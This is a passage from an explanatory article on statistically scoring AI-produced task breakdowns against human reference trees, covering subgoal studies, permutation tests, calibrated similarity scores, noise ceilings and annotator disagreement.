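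Participants then answered 21 questions. For ten trips, they chose a place they would visit along the way. For the same ten trips in a new order, they named the place they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would set none. In the last question, they chose a place for instant teleportation.

The researchers tested their theory with three search methods and compared it with two rival theories and several simple rules. Breadth-first search explores outwards from the start and remembers every place it has visited. Iterative deepening tries all routes up to one move long, then starts again with two moves, and so on, which takes longer but needs less memory. A random walk chooses each move at random. One rival theory picks the breakdown that gives the shortest description of all the solutions, and the other infers hidden regions of the map. One of the simple rules uses "betweenness",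 which is how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places. The table shows how much each predictor improved on the assumption that people choose at random. The teleportation figures are lower partly because each person answered only once.

| Predictor | Named subgoal | Place along the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
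| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |
| Shortest description of solutions | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Hidden regions | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Number of links | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Visits during the trips | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |

Betweenness beat every other theory, and planning cost with iterative deepening came second. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut to the plan with the lowest planning cost, since the two usually point to the same places. That's plausible, but betweenness depends only on the map, not on a search method. The experiment also couldn't show which search method participants used. It relied on the subgoals they reported, which agreed only modestly with their behavior. When several shortest routes were available,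 participants had taken one through their named subgoal 75.4% of the time, against 70.5% by chance.

The best split depends on the search method, and the clearest evidence for this comes from the calculations. A random walker gains nothing from a subgoal, because it often reaches the goal without passing through the subgoal. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the best three subgoals for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. For breadth-first search, they are one bottleneck (a position that connects otherwise separate parts of the puzzle) and two positions next to it. For a search of the same puzzle guided by an estimate of the remaining distance, they are evenly spaced bottlenecks.

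A capable AI may therefore be right to split a task differently from a person. If it can hold the whole town map in memory, it doesn't need the café. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the similar point that no level of detail suits every system that might carry out the subtasks. A low match with a human breakdown is then weak evidence of a fault. However, an overseer has a reason unrelated to planning to prefer the human split, because the overseer has to check the parts. If the formula used the time a person needs for checking instead of planning time, the best Z would be the easiest breakdown to oversee, even if the AI would do better with another.

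Any such reference is hard to calculate. Finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task, and it requires a complete map of the possible states, which exists for a puzzle but not for a transit plan. Subgoals also mark the divisions between groups of steps, not the groups themselves. If a stop at the café divides the walk into two parts, somebody still has to decide which part includes the café.

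### Task similarity from the models themselves

The LessWrong post on task structure suggests measuring which tasks a trained model treats as related, and lists twelve ways to do it. Some compare the model's internal activity on two tasks. Others disable parts of the model one at a time and check whether performance drops on both tasks, or compare the directions in which training on each task would push the model's weights. In a transfer test, researchers train the model on one task and then briefly on another, and compare it with a model trained for the same number of steps on the second task alone.

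To use any of these for a breakdown, researchers would need a set of examples for every step, such as many different questionnaires to pilot. Transfer tests also have to run in both directions for each pair of steps, which takes 56 runs for eight steps and 1,560 for forty. The results can differ by direction. When He and colleagues trained models on single operations, the models barely improved at long sequences of them, but training on the sequences largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. A dissimilarity matrix holds only one number per pair, so it would lose this difference.

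These methods measure shared computation. Writing the survey's questions and writing its report probably draw on many of the same abilities, but they come at opposite ends of the project. Also, if the reference comes from the model that wrote the breakdown, both may contain the same mistake. The post distinguishes the structure of a task from the structure that one system gives it, and suggests that agreement among different observers could help show that a task has a structure of its own. Its writers, who say they spent little time on it, offer the measures as starting points and warn that most of the numbers mean little on their own. They also think it plausible that models divide tasks quite differently from people.

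### Is there one right structure?

Herbert Simon made the classic argument for an objective structure in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. For example, a building might have well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, while the building as a whole takes days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it affects the other rooms only through its average temperature.

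Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles in a matrix. If the matrix lists the cubicles of each room together, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal. These blocks don't depend on anyone's opinion. In principle, we could do the same for a task by changing the result of one step and measuring how much of another we would have to redo. Steps that interact more strongly than some threshold form a group. As the threshold falls, groups merge to form a tree, and the threshold at which two steps first join the same group determines their distance in the tree.

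Simon also argued that this kind of structure makes problems solvable. A safe with ten dials and a hundred settings on each has 100¹⁰ combinations. If a faulty lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right setting, a burglar can solve each dial separately, in about 500 tries altogether. The division into dials is real, but it helps only a burglar who can hear the clicks, so even here the useful breakdown depends partly on the solver.

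Simon wasn't sure how much of the hierarchy lies in the world. He thought evolution would favor systems built from stable parts, but he noted that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our understanding. He left open which of these explains the hierarchy we see. He also pointed out that an outline has no place for links between details under different headings, and these are the links most likely to cause trouble when different people check different parts.

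Even if interactions are measurable, somebody has to decide which ones matter. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) divided one small program in two ways. The program takes lines of text, makes every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the back, and lists all the versions alphabetically. One breakdown follows the order of processing: read the lines, shift the words, sort, print. In the other, each module hides a design decision from the rest, such as how the computer stores the text. Both work, and Parnas observed that the finished programs could even be identical when they run.

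The two breakdowns differ when somebody wants to change the program. A new way of storing the text affects every module in the first breakdown but only one in the second. A matrix of how data flow during a run would therefore support different groupings from a matrix of which parts have to change together. Parnas preferred the second breakdown, but small experiments suggested that most programmers would propose something like the first. If the reference had been based on their groupings, the breakdown he preferred would have received a lower score.

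Peel and colleagues prove a related result for networks. Different processes, each with its own true groups, can produce the same network, so the links alone don't determine which grouping is right. For a task breakdown, researchers have to narrow the choice of reference according to its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a plan can run needs a dependency graph, while someone who wants to divide the checking among several people needs a structure in which few errors cross from one part to another. If two references are equally defensible, researchers can score the breakdown against both. They should choose the references before seeing the breakdown, because almost any tidy outline will match one if there are enough to pick from afterwards.

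## Permutation tests: is the match better than chance?

The breakdown that swaps b and c has a correlation of 0.87 with the survey's reference tree. To judge that number, we need to know what correlations the same outline would produce if we placed the eight steps in it at random. Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at the US National Institutes of Health, introduced a test of this kind in 1967 to detect whether cancer cases close together in space were also close together in time. RSA uses the same idea with stimuli in place of cancer cases.

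### Shuffling the steps

The test works as follows:

1. Score the breakdown's matrix against the reference matrix.
2. Shuffle the names of the steps in one of the matrices and leave the other alone.
3. Score the two matrices again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say K times.
5. Count how many of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the original one.

The p-value is the share of arrangements that do at least as well as the real one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, write it as

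p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ observed score) / (K + 1).

The added ones count the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so p can never be zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. For a short list of steps, we can check every arrangement instead of sampling, and p is then a simple fraction.

Shuffling names moves whole rows and columns of the matrix together. If b and g trade names, each takes over all seven of the other's distances, so the shuffled table still describes a tree of the same shape. Shuffling the 28 distances one by one would give tables that mostly don't describe any tree, because they would break the rule that the two largest distances among any three steps are equal. It would also understate the chance of an exact match. There are about 15 billion ways to arrange four 1s, eight 2s and sixteen 3s in the table, so the chance would appear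 to be one in 15 billion instead of the correct one in 315.

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the breakdown and the reference are unrelated, any assignment of names to positions is as likely as the one we observed. Then a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whichever correlation we use. The assumption can easily fail for lists of steps.

### The survey's 315 trees

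Eight steps can go into the eight positions of the tree in 8! = 40,320 ways, but many of these give the same tree, because swapping the two sides of any of its seven branching points doesn't change the tree. Each tree can be written in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there are 40,320/128 = 315 different trees. The table gives each tree's Pearson correlation with the reference.

| Correlation | Example | Number of trees | p-value |
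|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Same as the reference | 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.87 | b and c swapped | 4 | 0.016 |
| 0.73 | Right halves, wrong pairs in both | 4 | 0.029 |
| 0.46 | Right pairs, wrong halves | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.19 | d and e swapped | 32 | 0.14 |
| 0.13 | | 64 | 0.34 |
| 0.06 | | 64 | 0.54 |
| Below 0 | | 144 | |

Four steps can form two pairs in three ways, so each half has one right pairing and two wrong ones. Four trees therefore have the right halves but the wrong pairing in just one half, and the b–c swap is one of these. Adding the reference itself makes five trees, so p = 5/315 = 0.016. The textbook formula, which treats the 28 distances as independent, would put p well below one in a million.

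The d–e swap has p = 43/315 = 0.14, so the test can't distinguish it from a random outline, even though it puts six of the eight steps in the right half and gets two of the four pairs right. With so few steps, a partly correct plan can easily fail the test, so failing is only weak evidence that the plan is bad.

The choice of correlation also affects the p-values a little. Under tau-a or rho-a, the b–c swap keeps its p-value, while the d–e swap's falls to 27/315, or 0.086. The plan with the right pairs and wrong halves has p = 0.035 under Pearson or rho-a but 0.086 under tau-a. A researcher who tried several correlations and reported the one with the lowest p-value could get such a plan below the significance threshold.

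A vaguer plan has even fewer possible arrangements. Eight steps can be split into two groups of four in only 35 ways. If the plan has the right halves and no pairs, p is 1/35, or 0.029. If d and e then change places, p rises to 17/35, or 0.49, under tau-a or rho-a. Such a plan can therefore pass only if both halves are exactly right. Six steps can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a plan with that structure can never reach the 5% level.

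Nili and colleagues say that shuffling needs at least seven items, because six have only 720 possible orders. But they had not checked the method on very small sets, and their software requires at least 20 items. The stricter limit is more sensible for breakdowns, because many orders of the steps produce the same tree. For example, twenty steps divided into two groups of ten have 92,378 distinct arrangements.

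The number of items also limits what the test can detect. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023) showed this in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods*, using 10,000 simulations per setting. In one version, they gave each item two numbers with a correlation of 0.5 and calculated the distances from those numbers. A one-sided test detected the relation 15% of the time with 10 items, 49% with 25 and 83% with 50. In the other version, they imposed the same correlation directly on the distances, and the test detected it 96% of the time with only 10 items. The first version is probably the better guide for breakdowns, because a plan's distances all follow from where it puts each step.

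### What a significant result means

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the breakdown and the reference are somewhat related. The survey plan with the right pairs but wrong halves passes the test at the 5% level under Pearson's correlation, though few project managers would accept it. Its first main heading covers writing and piloting the questions and also cleaning and analysing the answers, while its second covers sampling, invitations and the report.

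Nili and colleagues call a significant relation "a very low bar" for a model of a brain region, because many models explain some part of the data. The same would hold for plans. Any model that has read a few project plans will probably put the charts near the text, and in a forty-step task that is enough for a tiny p-value. The p-value doesn't measure how good the match is, since it shrinks as the list gets longer even if the plan is no better. The test also can't show that one breakdown is better than another, because shuffling simulates the case where neither is related to the reference, and that comparison requires simulating the case where both match it equally well.

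The test is still worth running, mainly because it can rule results out. If a forty-step plan scores no better than random placement, there is no point in studying its score further.

### Tests made for trees

Shuffling the steps keeps the shape of the tree, but a model that plans freely also determines that shape. Biologists who compare evolutionary trees have developed a test that randomises both the shape of a tree and the position of each item in it.

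We can write the survey's reference tree as a line, with a number between each step and the next:

a 1 b 2 c 1 d 3 e 1 f 2 g 1 h

The distance between any two steps is the largest number between them. Steps a and c are at distance 2, and a is at distance 3 from every step on the far side of the 3. These seven numbers determine all 28 distances. A double-permutation test shuffles the seven numbers along the line, which gives a new tree with the same set of heights, and then shuffles the names of the steps as before. For example, the order 3, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 puts the first step under a main heading of its own and divides the other seven into a group of three and two pairs. The procedure can produce 11,907 different trees from the survey instead of 315, though some are more likely than others.

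Simulations in the 1990s suggested that trees need this second shuffle, because shuffling names alone gave fewer false alarms than it should and so missed some real matches. The effect is mild in the survey, where a test at the 5% level gives false alarms for 11 of the 315 trees (3.5%). Campbell, Legendre and Lapointe (2009), in *Assessing Congruence Among Ultrametric Distance Matrices*, later tried both procedures in a related test on randomly generated trees and found no difference in power. Shuffling the names is therefore probably enough for most purposes.

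Their test can also compare more than two trees at once. For example, a researcher could ask five models to plan the same task and test whether any of the plans agree. The test measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and shuffles the names to see how much agreement would arise by chance. The null hypothesis is that all the trees are unrelated, so a rejection shows only that at least two of them partly agree. Follow-up tests, which shuffle one tree at a time, then show which trees agree.

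The same three researchers tested this method further in *The performance of the Congruence Among Distance Matrices (CADM) test* (2011). They simulated DNA sequences that had evolved along known trees, with 10 to 100 species per tree, and compared the genetic distances. When the trees were unrelated, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. Real agreement was harder to detect with few species. With 10 species, the test detected agreement in 31% to 38% of cases when two of five trees were identical and the other three unrelated, and in at least 93% when three of the five were identical. They also tested sets of three trees that agreed only in part. The test missed more than half of these cases once a quarter of the species were in the wrong place if the trees had 10 species, but only once half were in the wrong place if they had 50.

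Agreement among plans doesn't make them right, of course. Five models with similar training data may all make the same mistake.

### When both structures follow the same order

The weakness of the Mantel test that matters most for breakdowns is that it assumes the items are exchangeable. This problem came to light in ecology. Ecologists often measure two things at the same places, such as a population's genes and the local climate, and ask whether places that differ in one also differ in the other. But nearby places tend to be alike in almost everything, which is called spatial autocorrelation, so the places aren't exchangeable.

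Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measured how often the Mantel test gives false alarms when the data have a spatial pattern. They scattered 50 sites over a square and generated two quantities that varied smoothly across it, independently of each other, so any significant result was a false alarm. They made 200 data sets for each setting and shuffled each one 10,000 times. When the quantities had no spatial pattern, the test worked as it should. With the strongest pattern, a test at the 5% level gave false alarms 25% to 40% of the time, and up to 55% of the time with 200 sites.

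But shuffling one map removes its smoothness. The shuffled scores therefore compare a smooth map with a scrambled one, while the real score compares two smooth maps. Two unrelated smooth maps often resemble each other by accident, for example because both happen to be high in the north. Their scores are therefore more spread out than the shuffled scores, even though both sets average about zero.

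A popular remedy is the partial Mantel test, which subtracts the part of each matrix that geographical distance predicts and then correlates the remainders. It failed almost as badly, because a straight-line fit on distance removes only a small part of a smooth pattern. Guillot and Rousset also tested it on a realistic case, comparing the elevation of 196 sites in Cameroon with an unrelated simulated quantity that varied across the sites as smoothly as infection with a parasitic worm does. The false alarm rate was 27.5%.

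Quilodrán and colleagues varied the strength of the pattern in each quantity separately and found excess false alarms only when both patterns were above a fairly low strength. They also simulated the genes of two unrelated bird-like species, each living in twelve populations arranged in a line. The test found too many relations between the two species when birds moved between neighbouring populations in both, but not when they moved in only one.

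A list of steps is much like that line of populations. Execution order can shape both the reference, because experts tend to think in phases, and the breakdown, because models write plans from start to finish. In the survey, the number of places between two steps in the list already correlates at 0.68 with their distance in the reference tree.

A program with no information about surveys can pass the test. If it halves the list from a to h and then halves each half, it produces ((ab)(cd))((ef)(gh)), which is the reference tree, with r = 1 and p = 0.003. Of the six orders that the survey's dependencies allow, two give the reference tree when halved this way, and the other four give the tree with b and c swapped. So a model that writes the steps in a workable order and halves the list regardless of what the steps are will always score at least 0.87, with a p-value of 0.016 or less.

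The shuffling test can't distinguish a plan whose headings group related steps from one that only puts the steps in a workable order. Finding such an order takes some understanding, so it arguably deserves credit, but an overseer who reads the headings wants to know whether the steps under each one belong together.

Ecologists have found better ways to shuffle. Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure*, generated random data that kept the spatial pattern of the original. This corrected the false alarm rate in every scenario they simulated. Quilodrán and colleagues mention a cruder remedy, a stricter threshold for significance, which reduces the false alarms but doesn't address their cause. For data on a regular grid, Guillot and Rousset point to a method that shifts the whole map instead of scrambling it. Applied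 to a list, this would move every step by the same number of places, wrapping the last ones round to the front. But eight steps have only eight such shifts, and two of them reproduce the reference tree, so p could never fall below 0.25.

A more promising comparison for breakdowns would use random outlines that keep the steps in order. An easy way to make them is to take the line of numbers from the double-permutation test and shuffle the seven numbers while leaving the names in place. For the survey, this produces 105 outlines, each of which divides the list into four runs of steps under two main headings. Their average correlation with the reference is 0.43, compared with exactly zero for the 315 shuffled trees.

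| Correlation | Share of shuffled trees at least as high | Share of in-order outlines at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 of 315 (0.3%) | 1 of 105 (1%) |
| 0.87 | 5 of 315 (1.6%) | 9 of 105 (9%) |
| 0.46 | 11 of 315 (3.5%) | 41 of 105 (39%) |

By this standard, the b–c swap is no longer significant, and a score of 0.46 is not unusual. Nobody seems to have tried the test on breakdowns, so researchers would first have to check its error rates in simulations. The test also doesn't account for blind halving. An exact match still has only a one in 105 probability, because random cuts rarely fall in the middle, but the blind halving program produces one every time. If we compared the plan only with in-order outlines of the same even shape, no test would be possible, because the reference is the only such outline.

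For a task like the survey, no statistical test can tell a thoughtful grouping from a halved list, so the researcher needs a different task. Suppose eight cooking steps alternate between a soup and a salad. The reference groups the steps by dish, then pairs the two earlier steps and the two later steps within each dish. Halving that list blindly gives a correlation of −0.08, so a model that scores well must have used something other than the order of the steps.

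### Choosing the best of many scores

A raw score means little unless we know what scores chance alone would give. The plan with d and e swapped scored 0.66 on the standard version of centered kernel alignment (CKA), but the average over all 315 trees is 0.58 and the lowest is 0.44.

Gröger and colleagues deal with this by moving the zero point. They shuffle the items, put the observed score and the shuffled ones in a single sorted list, and find the value τ that separates the top 5% from the rest. The calibrated score is

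calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ),

and if the result is negative, they set it to zero. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything that chance could easily produce scores 0. In the survey, τ is 0.19 for Pearson's correlation and 0.66 for CKA. In both cases it is the score of the d–e swap, whose calibrated score is therefore 0. The b–c swap has 0.87 on one measure and 0.94 on the other, but its calibrated score is 0.83 on both. (For tau-a, the maximum should be 0.59, the score of an exact copy.)

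Gröger and colleagues developed the method in response to a debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that the internal representations of AI models become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model is trained on images and the other on text. They point out two reasons larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Larger models are wider, so they represent each item with more numbers, which raises scores such as CKA even for random data. They also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so a deeper model has more chances to get a high score by chance.

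To correct for choosing the best layer, the test has to repeat that choice in every shuffle. For each shuffle, Gröger and colleagues apply the same reordering of the items to all the layers of one model, compare every pair of layers and keep the highest score. They compare the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima. When they generated random data for models with 2 to 128 layers, the uncorrected maximum rose with the number of layers, while the corrected one stayed flat. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum didn't solve the problem.

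They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For a measure that only compares each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models become more similar in which items they place close together, but not in the overall pattern of distances.

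*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes this conclusion. The neighbour measure ignores exact distances and CKA doesn't, so the contrast may have nothing to do with local and global structure. The paper adds a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It links all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that both networks share. After the same correction, with 500 shuffles, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, and agreement generally grew with model size. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement fell at about the same rate on the local and global measures. This is another reason to prefer scores based on rank order when comparing breakdowns.

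The correction for picking the best score is useful for breakdowns because a researcher may have several defensible references and report the one that fits best. Suppose a plan has a correlation of 0.87 with one of two references for the survey, and the two references divide the steps into different halves. Any tree that scores 0.87 or more against a reference has the same halves as that reference, so no tree can score that high against both. Five of the 315 trees reach 0.87 for each reference, making ten in all, so p rises from 5/315 (0.016) to 10/315 (0.032). With four such references, p is 20/315 (0.063), and the match is no longer significant.

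The same applies if a developer asks a model for twenty outlines and shows an auditor the best one. For each shuffle of the reference, the auditor would have to score all twenty outlines and keep the highest score. The auditor can only do this if the developer hands over the other nineteen.

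## Noise ceilings: how good could the match be?

Shuffling the steps gives the scores that luck alone would produce. To interpret a breakdown's score, we also need to know the highest score it could realistically reach. If several people supply the reference and they disagree, even a correct breakdown will average less than 1. For example, if one engineer groups the survey's pilot with writing the questions and another groups it with sending the invitations, no breakdown can match both.

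Brain researchers have the same problem, because no two people's scans give quite the same matrix. They therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the average score that the true structure would reach given the disagreement in the data. The method also works for human judgements. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), each model made the same predictions for everyone who saw the same set of stimuli. Since those participants gave different answers, even an ideal model could not have agreed with all of them. Likewise, no single breakdown can fully match several annotators who disagree.

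### An upper and a lower bound

Nobody knows the true structure, so Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone's matrices and take the mean of the correlations. For the lower bound, they do the same but leave each person's own matrix out of the average it is compared with.

No breakdown can have a higher mean correlation with the annotators' matrices than their average does, provided we first rescale each matrix to the same mean and spread (for Pearson's correlation) or convert it to ranks (for Spearman's). The average's score is therefore an upper bound, but it overestimates what the true structure would score because the average includes each annotator's quirks and mistakes. With three annotators, each person's own matrix makes up a third of the average we compare it with.

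Leaving the person out removes this advantage, but the average then comes from fewer people. This makes it a noisier version of the true structure, so it predicts the missing person less well than the true structure would, and the lower bound is too low. Schütt and colleagues describe both bounds as scores for an overly flexible model that can set every distance separately. The upper bound is the model's score on the people it was fitted to, and the lower bound is its score on somebody new.

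Some studies report only one estimate of the noise ceiling. Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, use the leave-one-out average and call it an upper bound. By Nili and colleagues' reasoning, this average is an underestimate, so a good model may well exceed it.

### Three annotators and one survey

Suppose three people each draw a tree for the survey. Annotators 1 and 2 draw the reference tree, and annotator 3 draws the version with d and e swapped. The correlation between the two trees is c = 20/104, or 0.19. Both trees have the same mean and spread, so we can average the distances directly, with the reference tree counting twice. The correlations with this average are

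reference tree: (2 + c) / √(5 + 4c) = 0.91

d–e swap: (1 + 2c) / √(5 + 4c) = 0.58.

For the lower bound, we correlate annotator 1's tree with the average of one reference tree and one swapped tree, which gives (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c), or 0.77. The result is the same for annotator 2. For annotator 3, the other two trees are both the reference, so the correlation is c.

| Annotator | Tree | Correlation with the average of all three | Correlation with the average of the other two |
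|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Reference | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 3 | d and e swapped | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Mean | | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The ceiling therefore runs from 0.58 to 0.80. A model that produces the reference tree scores 1, 1 and 0.19 against the three annotators, an average of 0.73, which is inside the range. A model that produces the swapped tree averages 0.46, which is below the range.

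All these numbers depend on the choice of correlation. Under rho-a, the ceiling runs from 0.46 to 0.67, the reference tree averages 0.56 and the swapped tree averages 0.34. Even if all three annotators had drawn the reference tree, the ceiling would be only 0.79, the score of an exact copy. Schütt and colleagues recommend rho-a partly because there is a formula for its ceiling. For tau-a, no efficient method finds the best possible matrix, so researchers have to approximate it.

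The range is wide because there are only three annotators. *AVID* (2026), a set of brain scans of visual imagery, has only two recordings per stimulus, and its documentation treats the resulting ceilings as rough checks on repeatability, not precise upper bounds. Ceilings estimated from three annotators call for similar caution.

### Reaching a low ceiling

Suppose annotator 2 had swapped d and f instead of drawing the reference tree. Now all three trees differ, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.19. The upper bound drops to 0.68 and the lower bound to 0.25. The tree with d and e swapped still averages 0.46, but that score is now well inside the range, so the breakdown passes only because the annotators agree less.

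A breakdown that reaches a low ceiling may therefore still be wrong, because the data are too weak to reveal the error. Schütt and colleagues say only that a model that is not significantly below the ceiling "cannot be statistically rejected". In this example, all three annotators' trees reach the ceiling, though they barely resemble one another and at most one can be the true structure. When the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1, Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment. For breakdowns, that probably means defining the steps more clearly and telling annotators what the grouping is for. Recruiting more annotators brings the two bounds closer together but doesn't increase agreement between annotators.

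A high ceiling can also mislead. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for several common estimates and points out that noise shared between recordings inflates all of them, because they count it as signal. Annotators can share noise too. If all three had halved the list of steps without thinking about surveys, they would have agreed perfectly, and a model that did the same would reach the resulting ceiling of 1.

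### When the average is nobody's view

The noise ceiling treats disagreement as error around a single true structure, which is often a poor description of how people group things. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) sorted drawings of 344 concepts by visual similarity. Drawings of donuts mostly followed one form, but drawings of pizza split into slices and whole pizzas, so averaging the two would give a shape that nobody drew.

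The same thing happens with the survey. In the average of the original three annotators' trees, c and d are at distance 1.67, c and e at 2.33, and d and e at 3. No tree whose leaves are all equally far from the root can have these distances, because the two largest distances among any three of its leaves must be equal (*Tropical medians by transportation*, 2022). No breakdown could therefore score 0.80. Of the 315 trees with the survey's shape, the reference tree scores highest, at 0.73.

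With more annotators, even that tree falls below the noise ceiling. If nine people split six to three between the same two trees, the upper bound stays at 0.80 and the lower bound rises to 0.75. The reference tree, which two thirds of the annotators drew, still averages 0.73. Both trees look deficient compared with a blend of the two, which no one could write as an outline.

A minority tree can fall below the ceiling even when it is a sensible breakdown. Swapping d and e is hard to defend, but suppose annotator 3 had swapped c and h instead. One half of the project would then contain the questions, the pilot, the invitations and the report's text, and the other would contain the sample, the cleaning, the analysis and the charts. A writer and a statistician could sensibly divide a survey this way. Every number in the example would stay the same, because any swap of two steps across the top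 division changes the distances by the same amount. A model that proposed this division would average 0.46, below the ceiling, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had misunderstood the task.

Maier and colleagues studied models that make a separate prediction for each person. When people's brains differ, the usual estimates of the ceiling for such models settle below its true value, however many recordings researchers collect. Maier and colleagues note that RSA avoids this bias because it makes one prediction for everybody. So for RSA, the bounds are a fair estimate of how well a single compromise could do, but we don't want a compromise when there are two good answers.

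### Telling a second view from a mistake

We need some evidence that annotator 3's tree isn't a mistake before accepting it as a legitimate alternative. The simplest check is to ask annotator 3 again.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people 36 questions each, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and asked every question twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about 50% of the time, so most of the disagreement wasn't carelessness. Participants also tended to overestimate how many others would agree with them. Engineers who draw a tree may likewise overestimate how many others would draw the same one.

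Marti and colleagues then grouped people with similar answers. Their statistical model is weighted toward a small number of groups, but adds one when people disagree more than the 88% figure would explain. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. That would be too many groups to use as references for a breakdown, though trees for a concrete project may vary less than ideas about politicians. A panel of three is also far too small for this kind of analysis.

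Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest a method that takes less effort. They study language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Researchers usually check these grades against human ratings. The paper distinguishes three reasons why human ratings differ: people interpret the material differently, they lose attention, or they find two answers reasonable but the questionnaire makes them pick one. To address the third, the researchers let people mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested this method on five commercial models that rated how toxic comments were. The usual method, which reduces the human ratings to one correct label per comment, chose a model that performed 34% worse than the one their method chose.

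For breakdowns, this would mean asking each expert to draw every tree they would accept. Annotators 1 and 2 might well accept the division between writer and statistician once they had thought of it. If all three annotators reject the d–e swap, including the one who drew it, it was a mistake.

### Several accepted references and their cost

Biologists face the same choice when different genes give different evolutionary trees for the same species. A common solution is the majority-rule consensus, which keeps only the groups found in more than half of the trees. *Tracing evolutionary links between species* (2014) proves that these groups always fit together into a valid tree, which averaging the distances doesn't guarantee. But the consensus discards the minority view. In the survey, the consensus of the three annotators is the reference tree. If the annotators split evenly between the reference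 and the d–e swap, only the pairs ab and gh would survive, and the consensus would lose both main headings.

Makarenkov, Barseghyan and Tahiri (2023), in *Inferring multiple consensus trees and supertrees using clustering*, review methods that sort the trees into clusters first and build a consensus for each cluster. In one of their examples, four trees form two similar pairs. The consensus of all four has no groups, while the consensus of each pair keeps its structure. To sort the trees, many of these methods compare them two at a time and count the groupings that appear in only one of the two. Some of the methods always return at least two clusters, so they would find two "views" among annotators who differ only by accident.

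For breakdowns, we could then score each plan against the nearest accepted reference. The plan for a writer and a statistician would score 1 instead of 0.46. This is fairer than using a single reference, which can be too strict a standard for plans, according to *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025). But each extra reference makes the test more lenient. With two references that have different main headings, twice as many random trees score 0.87 or higher. If annotator 3 was merely careless, the mistake becomes an accepted answer, and any model that makes the same mistake scores 1.

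Lenient scoring can also hide differences between plans. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes this problem in language models that rate each response on its own. The researchers compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences between responses. Counting ties as correct raised agreement to 92.6% in one case, but ties were so common that the ratings did little to separate better responses from worse ones. A long list of accepted trees could have the same effect, with most plans scoring near the top.

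Schütt and colleagues offer some protection with a selection model, in which they assume that one of several matrices is correct without specifying which. They pick the best-fitting matrix on one part of the data and score it on another. Similarly, a researcher could choose the nearest reference using half of the steps and calculate the score from the rest. This is reasonable for forty steps, but the survey's eight would leave only six distances in each half, too few to choose a reference or calculate a score.

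Clustering also requires more annotators. When annotator 3 is alone in a cluster, there is nobody else to average, so we can't calculate a lower bound for that view. Each accepted view needs several annotators of its own, which soon becomes expensive when they are engineers.

### Repeated plans from one model

A model's answers also vary between runs. If we ask a model for the survey plan ten times, it might produce the reference tree seven times and the d–e swap three times. A single run would score either 1 or 0.19 against the reference, while the average over all ten would be 0.76. A study should report both the average and the spread.

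*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this kind of variation in six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model did each of 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always behaved identically. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and converted the result to a similarity score, where 1 means the sequences are identical. Similarity averaged 0.87 overall, but 0.79 on deliberately vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. A request to plan a large project is probably closer to the vague ones.

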